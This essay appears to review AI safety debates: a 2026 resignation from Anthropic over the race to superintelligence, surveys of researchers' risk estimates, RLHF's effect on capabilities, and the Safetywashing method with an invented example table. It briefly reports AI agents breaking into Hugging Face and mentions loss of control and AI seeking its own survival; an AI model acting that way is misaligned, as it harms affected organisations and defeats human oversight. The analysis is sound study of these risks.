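On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible. Alexander makes a very similar argument about the race, but Coxon no longer accepted it as a reason to keep building.

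In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but thought that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* adds that he found the company's safety work sincere. He thought no company could build such powerful AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown. He was hopeful about coordination between American companies. Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* reports that he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

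Several researchers agreed with much of this in public and kept their jobs. Nolan, The Irish Times and The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* report their statements:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.
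- Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the company's more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that existing methods can only nudge AI towards better behavior.
- Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down.
- Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.
- Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

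These numbers are personal guesses, and the most worried employees may have been the most likely to speak. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some critics repeated the charge of regulatory capture and added that the companies were exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations. Others called the resignation part of a coordinated plot, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Coxon said he made the decision alone and then asked friends and safety advocates for advice. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive unlikely, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

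People with similar fears made different choices. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team in August to work outside the companies, at METR. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the week Coxon resigned. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Christiano wrote that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without more robust alignment. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group to help staff hold companies to their safety commitments, and asked those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage.

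### How Alexander's reasons have held up

Access to models let Anthropic's researchers replay the Mythos 5 attack and correct the company's explanation of it. But Britain's AI Security Institute, an outside body, ran its own replays, so the value of access is partly a reason to give outsiders more of it. Working inside also creates a conflict of interest, because a safety team that depends on access to frontier models needs its company to keep up in the race. *The Checklist*, an essay on Anthropic's safety plans, says that safety work there depends largely on access to frontier technology and lists a failed training run among the things that could threaten it.

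Goodwill toward AI safety has held up better than Alexander feared, at least inside the leading companies. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Alexander had used Meta as his example of a careless developer. Safety advocates had by then spent years calling for pauses and bans, and this evidently did not turn these researchers against safety. The signatures are little evidence of what academics or open-weight developers think.

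Alexander's reasoning about the race has held up worst. The companies he trusted most stayed at or near the front, as he wanted, but none gained a large enough lead to study safety at its own pace. He admitted in 2022 that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Warnings from people outside the companies may also have contributed to the race. Transformer's *Book Review* observes that Yudkowsky's accounts of how powerful AI could become also drew people into building it. Alexander was right to worry about China, though, whose start-ups now have competitive models.

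He also hoped that friendly companies would slow down as they approached superintelligence and help write regulations. Some of this has happened. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). But smaller-scale research continued. In late August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

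The companies also signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September and asked for binding rules, but Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December. Companies worry that agreeing among themselves to pause could violate antitrust law. Safety researchers' strategy of working inside the companies can't be credited with all of the slowdown, which followed the Hugging Face attack, the employees' statement and a resignation that millions of people read about.

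### Evidence that working inside lowers risk

A full record of the occasions when safety staff wanted to delay or change a project and managers did not would help show whether working inside AI companies does any good. It would have to include the arguments that safety staff lost, which companies have little reason to publish. A list of safety improvements would not be enough, because companies might have made them anyway to satisfy customers. According to Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can't be released safely. It will count in favor of working inside if managers hold those models back until the employees' objections have been met, and against it if they release them with the problems unsolved.

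Independent testers could also give every company's models the same tests and see whether models from companies with more powerful safety teams have fewer dangerous failures. Counting the incidents companies disclose won't work, because a company that looks harder and reports honestly will seem worse. Any benefit would still have to outweigh the harm from speeding up rivals and from safety research that makes AI more capable.

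Safety teams could test part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument by predicting, before a new model exists, which of their methods will still work on it. If the predictions were repeatedly correct, a sudden breakdown of those methods would seem less likely, though still possible, while repeated errors would be a strong reason to stop AI development.

Anthropic's delay could test whether a company will keep its word. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January. The test would provide much better evidence if Anthropic published its criteria now and let someone outside the company decide whether it had met them.

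## What AI researchers say they want

Yann LeCun, Timnit Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky are better known than most people who work on AI, and surer of their opinions. Surveys are the best evidence of what less famous researchers want, although they covered different groups and used different questions.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a wider group, including scientists who use AI in other fields. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested how well 111 experts knew the ideas behind safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence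 (AAAI), a scientific society, polled 475 members in a survey led by the AI researcher Francesca Rossi. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes that survey.

Two smaller polls date from 2026. In February, organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, polled attendees beforehand, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public. In October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

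| Survey | Date | Who answered | Response rate | A main question, in short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 authors from six leading AI venues | 15% | If machines can do every task better than people, how likely is an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction? |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers on a preprint website | 7.6% started; 4.3% in the final data | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
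| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics | About 10% | Do you agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks? |
| AAAI panel | Published March 2025 | 475 AAAI members | Not given | Which matters more, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI)? |
| Safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 people attending the summit | Not given | How likely is human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100? |
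| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 authors of AI papers | Not given | Should the development of frontier AI slow down, pause or keep its present pace? |

In the three surveys with known response rates, at least 85% of the people invited did not answer. This would matter most if people who fear AI were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent that by paying respondents and revealing little about the topic beforehand. Only about 10% of their respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so people already preoccupied with AI's dangers don't seem to have dominated the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment and assume that their respondents were more interested than most in such questions.

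### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. About two-thirds of all respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

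Small changes of wording moved the answers. Grace and colleagues also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median estimate was 5% when respondents were asked about AI advances in general and 10% when they were asked only about people failing to control AI. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because loss of control is just one way AI advances could cause these outcomes. The share of respondents who put the chance at 10% or more was 47% for the first question and 51% for the second. This small difference doubled the median because it crossed the halfway mark and many people choose either 5% or 10% as a round number.

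Other wording effects were much larger. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but put the 50% date for every occupation at 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be harder to sway, but the 5% figure is still rough.

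O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, arguing that it treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey was biased towards alarm. There are grounds for suspicion, since Katja Grace, whose team ran the survey, had publicly argued for considering a slowdown, and the funding came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. However, the share of respondents to her team's surveys who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

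Different researchers got a broadly similar result without asking for percentages. In a 2022 survey of people who had published at conferences on language technology, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausibly" is vague, and only 327 of 6,323 people took part. Even so, a large minority of AI researchers seem to take the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

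In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, either to a large extent or almost entirely. A researcher can hold this view and still believe that the risks are real.

### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

Seventy percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. This is the strongest survey evidence that academic machine-learning researchers support the safety field, and a low response rate probably can't account for the result. Support among everyone invited would be below half only if fewer than about 46% of nonrespondents agreed, more than 20 points below the share among respondents.

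But the question was easy to say yes to. Grace and colleagues defined safety research broadly, as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks beyond what better capabilities would achieve anyway. Adding biased AI to the examples for half of the respondents made no difference to the answers. They also did not say where the money, computing power or staff would come from.

Respondents were less enthusiastic when asked about a particular safety problem. They read a summary of Stuart Russell's warning that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Most (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and most thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

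Researchers were split almost evenly on how fast AI should progress. Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. They asked respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so a slowdown would not let a rival get ahead. Since 70% wanted more safety research and 39% wanted faster progress, at least about 9% must want both, so not everyone who supports safety research also supports a pause.

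The other surveys found a similar spread. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 40% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Someone happy with the current pace could also have disagreed, so the 40% may not all want to slow down. Field asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% said as fast as possible, 28% said soon, 42% said eventually but not soon, and 7% said never. Industry respondents were more likely to say as fast as possible (36%), but that figure is consistent with five people out of 14.

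O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents to the AAAI survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. This does not clearly show that they disagree with the companies racing to build AGI, because few people would say they want an unacceptable balance, and a company could reply that it is pursuing AGI with an acceptable one. The finding that 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI is easier to interpret. The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025) reports that many researchers regarded company leaders' claims about imminent superhuman AI as marketing. Those researchers may put AGI second as much because of what they think is achievable as because of what they think is safe.

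### Benefits, openness and company influence

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London sent their survey to 99,516 authors. About three-quarters of those who answered worked at universities or research organizations, and a quarter were in the United States. Tech Brew reports that 54% of respondents expected more benefits than risks from AI, 33% expected about as much of each, and 9% expected more risks.

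A majority of the researchers thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced AI models to be open source. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world effects. Only one in four would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images.

These researchers' preference for open source is their clearest disagreement with many safety advocates. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source" or mention dangerous models, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks. A researcher who wants to inspect a medical model might still object to publishing one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Holding creators responsible is also hard to reconcile with openness, as Fei-Fei Li argued when she opposed SB 1047. If "most" means more than half, at least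 a sixth of the respondents must have supported both open source and holding creators responsible.

O’Donovan and colleagues repeated some questions from surveys of the British public, mostly a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. The two groups differed most over benefits:

- 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI at least matched the risks, compared with 57% of the public.
- 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.
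- Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. Both groups' most common choices from a list of possible harms were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's next choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was people spending less time with each other.

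47% of academic researchers and 37% of the public said companies should need a creator's explicit permission to use their work as training data. Much of this gap arises because 25% of the public sample had no opinion, compared with 5% of the researchers. Among those with an opinion, the figure is about 49% in both groups. The comparison is loose because the researchers came from 92 countries, though O'Donovan and colleagues found no major differences between researchers in Britain and those elsewhere.

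The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers preferred to involve the public "downstream, not upstream". They did not necessarily want the public's help in choosing what to build. Researchers at companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

### The claim that only 3% worry most about existential risk

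O'Donovan and colleagues' best-known result came from asking, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories and placed 3.4% under existential risk. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Responsible AI UK answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". In their abstract, O'Donovan and colleagues give the figure as 3% and contrast it with the prominence of existential risk in the media and in policy.

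The figure is accurate, but it leaves out answers about closely related dangers.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | AI that people can't control or that doesn't share human values |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
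| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People losing control over their lives, or a sense of meaning, to automation |
| Total | 12.0% | |

The real total is somewhat lower, because one answer could go into as many as three categories. The shares for all 51 categories add up to about 137%, so answers were often counted more than once. The shares for four categories about the use of AI add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues say that nearly 25% of answers fell into at least one of them. A similar overlap would reduce the 12% to about 11%.

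Even 11% may be too high or too low, depending on what counts as safety. It includes people who wrote about losing a sense of purpose to automation, who probably weren't thinking of extinction. But it leaves out malicious use, which safety research also covers and which was the most common worry, at 10.6%. Adding malicious use would raise the maximum to about 23%, although the category includes complaints about armies and greedy corporations as well as criminals.

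Researchers who named a different worry first may still care about extinction. Only 4.5% of the answers were about bias, yet almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. There were so many possible answers that even the most popular got barely a tenth of the total.

Grace and colleagues found results that fit this reading. They asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. A researcher could easily tell O'Donovan and colleagues that misinformation was the biggest worry and also tell Grace and colleagues that there was a 5% chance of human extinction.

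O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Their respondents did worry mainly about how people use AI, but 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable, which is not how most people think about a normal technology. Those who agreed were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who disagreed) and to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

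Asking which risks are most severe gives yet another ranking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's. The experts expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralization of power, and false information, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel was not a random sample, and only some of its members were AI researchers. Still, the results suggest that a danger almost nobody names first in answer to an open question can rank near the top when people compare how much damage each danger could do.

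MIT Sloan reports that the panel gave AI developers and governments most of the responsibility for reducing these risks, but expected users and the public to suffer most of the harm.

### Whether skeptics know the safety literature

Field surveyed experts to find out why they disagree so much about AI risk. One of his explanations is that many have never read the arguments. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, because those things help with almost any goal. It is central to the case that AI could become dangerous without anyone intending it. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", here meaning the supervision of AI more capable than people.

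(Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. His detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

Respondents who knew these terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research.

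Field's own results give several reasons to doubt that ignorance explains skepticism about AI risk. Knowing about instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. The sample included ten safety researchers, who naturally knew the terms and were worried. And people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also had each participant read a short text, such as a warning by Russell or a news article that avoided the subject of extinction, but the texts barely changed anyone's opinion. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, a clear explanation from a famous AI researcher would probably have had more effect.

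Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought these risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. It is reasonable to hold both views, since an engineer can think the press exaggerates the risk of bridges collapsing and still want bridge designers to worry about it.

Only 17% agreed that safety work "often slows important progress and wastes time". This is evidence against the claim that AI researchers see safety as an obstacle, especially as industry respondents disagreed most strongly. But the statement combines two claims. A researcher who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth the delay would have to disagree with it, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how many respondents think safety work causes delays.

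### How safety leaders' answers compare

The 59 safety leaders who answered in February 2026 gave a median chance of 25% that humanity would go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. The lowest was the same as the median answer to Grace and colleagues' question about extremely bad outcomes.

The safety leaders' question covered only the years up to 2100, while Grace and colleagues asked about the long run. That difference alone should have made the leaders' figure lower. Other differences push it up. The leaders' question didn't mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. It counted permanent disempowerment, which some of the leaders did not think would necessarily be bad, and one put the chance of extinction itself below 10%. More than two years had also passed, and AI had become much more capable.

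Much of the gap probably comes from who the respondents were. The organizers invited leaders in the field of existential risk, and people are more likely to spend their careers on that risk if they think it is high. One safety researcher complained that the guests were heavily selected for a particular outlook and represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Surveying only this group is a misleading way to gauge wider opinion.

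The two groups' answers overlap, even though their medians differ fivefold. A quarter of the safety leaders gave 14% or less, while between 41% and 51% of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave 10% or more when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Many machine-learning researchers are therefore about as worried as the less worried safety leaders.

The organizers asked the safety leaders whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into addressing various dangers. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more effort to stop people from using AI to seize power, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less effort put into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI to take longer. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three fields that most needed significantly more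 resources, fewer than chose political advocacy or policy work.

This brings safety leaders closer to other AI researchers. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 73% thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents disliked the industry's power over research. Safety leaders and academic researchers disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but both worry about who will control AI. Still, the leaders were saying where extra effort would help most, so a leader who wants less additional work on misaligned AI may think that it is the greatest danger and that it already gets most of the field's attention.

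### Opinion since the July 2026 incidents

All the larger surveys predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Cybernews polled researchers after that, from 1 to 9 October. Playtech reports that 39.2% of them wanted frontier AI development to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

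Support for slowing down had already spread well before then, since 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents preferred slower progress in 2023. In the Cybernews survey, about 55% favored slowing or pausing, which is 20 points higher. A random sample of 103 people can easily be off by ten points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 20. However, Cybernews asked only about frontier AI, while Grace and colleagues asked about global AI progress. An academic who studies small medical models could want OpenAI to slow down and everyone else to speed up. The surveys also reached different people, and 44% of the Cybernews sample came from Europe. The incidents may well have changed researchers' minds, but these two surveys aren't enough to establish that.

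Cybernews also asked about the greatest risk from AI in the next ten years. According to Playtech, 37.9% chose misuse by people, 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% chose misaligned AI. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, only 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control. The summer's events may explain some of this difference. The format may too, because people choosing from a short list that includes misalignment will pick it more often than people who have to think of it themselves.

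Nearly half of the same researchers (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, and 29% expected it to be bad. Yet 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. As in 2023, many researchers expected AI to turn out well but also thought it might go terribly wrong.

The *Pacing the Frontier* petition gives some idea of opinion inside the leading companies, which surveys of published authors mostly don't capture. But a petition records only the people who agree with it, and some who don't sign may agree with much of it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that companies might have to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*.

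### A survey that could settle more of the dispute

In most of these surveys, researchers could support safety without giving anything up. A better survey would make them choose, for example by asking them to divide $100 million of public money among more capable models, fixing faults in current products, research on losing control of AI, and research on discrimination. It could also ask whether a company should release a useful model now with a 2% chance of a serious accident, or first spend six months reducing that chance to 1%.

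Safety researchers, academics in other parts of machine learning, and company engineers would have to answer the same questions at the same time. Samples drawn from lists of published authors would miss many of the engineers, so companies would have to let an independent polling organization survey their staff confidentially. Everyone would name their greatest worry and also rate a fixed list of risks, which would prevent another argument like the one over the 3%. About 370 people from each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. Persuading reluctant people to answer would be a better use of money than making the sample much larger.

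The organizers would also need to question the same people every year. Then, if another AI agent broke into a hospital or a bank, they could see who changed their mind, instead of comparing two different groups of people.

If the groups divided the money in similar ways, it would be hard to argue that safety research has drifted away from the rest of the field. But if academics stopped supporting more safety research when the money came from their own grants, Grace and colleagues' finding that 70% of respondents thought it deserved more priority would be much weaker evidence of agreement.

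## Whether safety research makes AI more capable

The same research can advance both safety and capabilities, so a survey that asks people to divide money between them separates two things that overlap. For example, a coding agent that follows its instructions more reliably is safer and also earns its developer more. The developer can spend the extra money on a stronger model and use the agent to help build it, so people who fear rapid AI progress may end up worse off.

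In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general AI capability that result from safety research. They don't regard capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model may avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it.

Faster progress also leaves safety researchers less time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their models twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work.

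### What InstructGPT changed

The most disputed example is RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, expected it to fail when people could no longer judge whether an AI's actions were good. He wanted a working version so that researchers could study those failures and develop something better. His team started with simulated robots and Atari games and later moved to language models.

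By 2022 OpenAI was using the method on requests from its customers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

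GPT-3 often could do what a customer wanted but did something else. In one example, the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. RLHF mostly changed how much of a model's ability people could use, which is what matters to a company selling access to it. It did not make the small model more knowledgeable than the large one.

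Some of the improvements also made InstructGPT safer. In tasks such as summarizing, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful. But it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic, because it was better at following instructions. It showed no clear improvement on bias.

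The RLHF stage for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. That is a strong commercial argument for alignment research, but it is also why some safety researchers came to regret this work.

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on tests of answering questions about a passage, completing descriptions of everyday events, and translating French into English. Such a loss is called an alignment tax, a term that also covers the time or money developers give up to make a model safer. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing GPT-3's original training task, predicting ordinary text, into the RLHF stage. The losses shrank on every test, and raters liked the answers about as much as those from RLHF alone. The new model beat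 GPT-3 at completing the everyday descriptions but still trailed it in translation and on two tests of questions about passages. The researchers wanted a small tax because a large one would tempt developers to use unaligned models.

### Christiano's defense and his critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, in November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and Google and Microsoft were soon competing to catch up. Some people in the safety community thought alignment researchers had helped start a race.

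Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 forum post. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have solved the basic ones, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same components as RLHF. For example, debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also needs a way to train models on expensive human judgements. Building RLHF taught researchers how to turn such ideas into working systems.

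He thought the harm was small because other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became profitable, and safety researchers were a small share of the people advancing AI. Keeping models hard to use might also have hidden how capable they were, leading to a more sudden jump later. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Even losing a week seemed minor to him, because so few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018 that they could achieve little in that time.

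One critic replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but accepted it as plausible once the critic explained that it was a share of all AI investment, which the critic put at $200–500 billion for 2023. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was more like eight to sixteen.

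They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought its free, simple chat window mattered more, and that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF. OpenAI's results are evidence against the second claim, because raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written answers. But OpenAI also had a better form of imitation, which trained a model on the answers people rated highest. Christiano had seen only modest differences between a model trained that way and its successor, which used RLHF.

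The critic also cited as evidence Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was notorious for its aggressive answers and apparently hadn't been trained with RLHF. The lack of RLHF was an outsider's guess, however, and another commenter suspected that Microsoft had just trained the chatbot badly.

Another objection is that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and sped up dangerous technology if they wouldn't have. He answered that most research matters because it makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but having RLHF sooner is only a benefit if researchers can use the extra time, and Christiano conceded that the follow-up methods he had in mind needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. He could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else.

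### Measuring whether a safety test tracks capability

Arguments about one method depend heavily on guesses about what would have happened without it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked a narrower question that they could answer with data: do more capable models automatically do better on safety tests? If so, a developer could raise its safety score just by building a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety. Their method has four steps:

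1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and 26 chat models.
2. Put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
3. Find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. A model's total under those weights is its capability score. This one number captured about 71% of the variation in the chat models' test results.
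4. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety test, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they have no overall tendency to agree or disagree, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is the method applied to five invented models, with higher safety scores meaning safer behavior.

| Model | Mathematics | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks | Resistance to flattering users |
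|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 45 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 30 | 70 | 0.0 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Correlation with capability | | | | 0.9 | 0.0 | −0.9 |

(A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.)

With only two capability tests whose scores tend to rise together, the weights are always equal, so a model's capability score is the sum of its two standardized scores divided by √2. Model B is average in mathematics, so its standardized score there is 0. Its reading score is 10 points below the average of 60, and dividing by the standard deviation of 14.1 gives −0.71. Adding the two and dividing by √2 gives Model B a capability score of −0.5.

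For truthfulness, the two rankings differ only in the order of B and C. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. B and C each differ by one place, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The developer of model A could therefore expect a more capable model to score better on truthfulness, even without working on truthfulness. The increase in capability would probably also make flattery worse.

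### Which safety tests rose with capability

Ren and colleagues found high correlations for about half of the safety tests they examined. They counted correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, two of their capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
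| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
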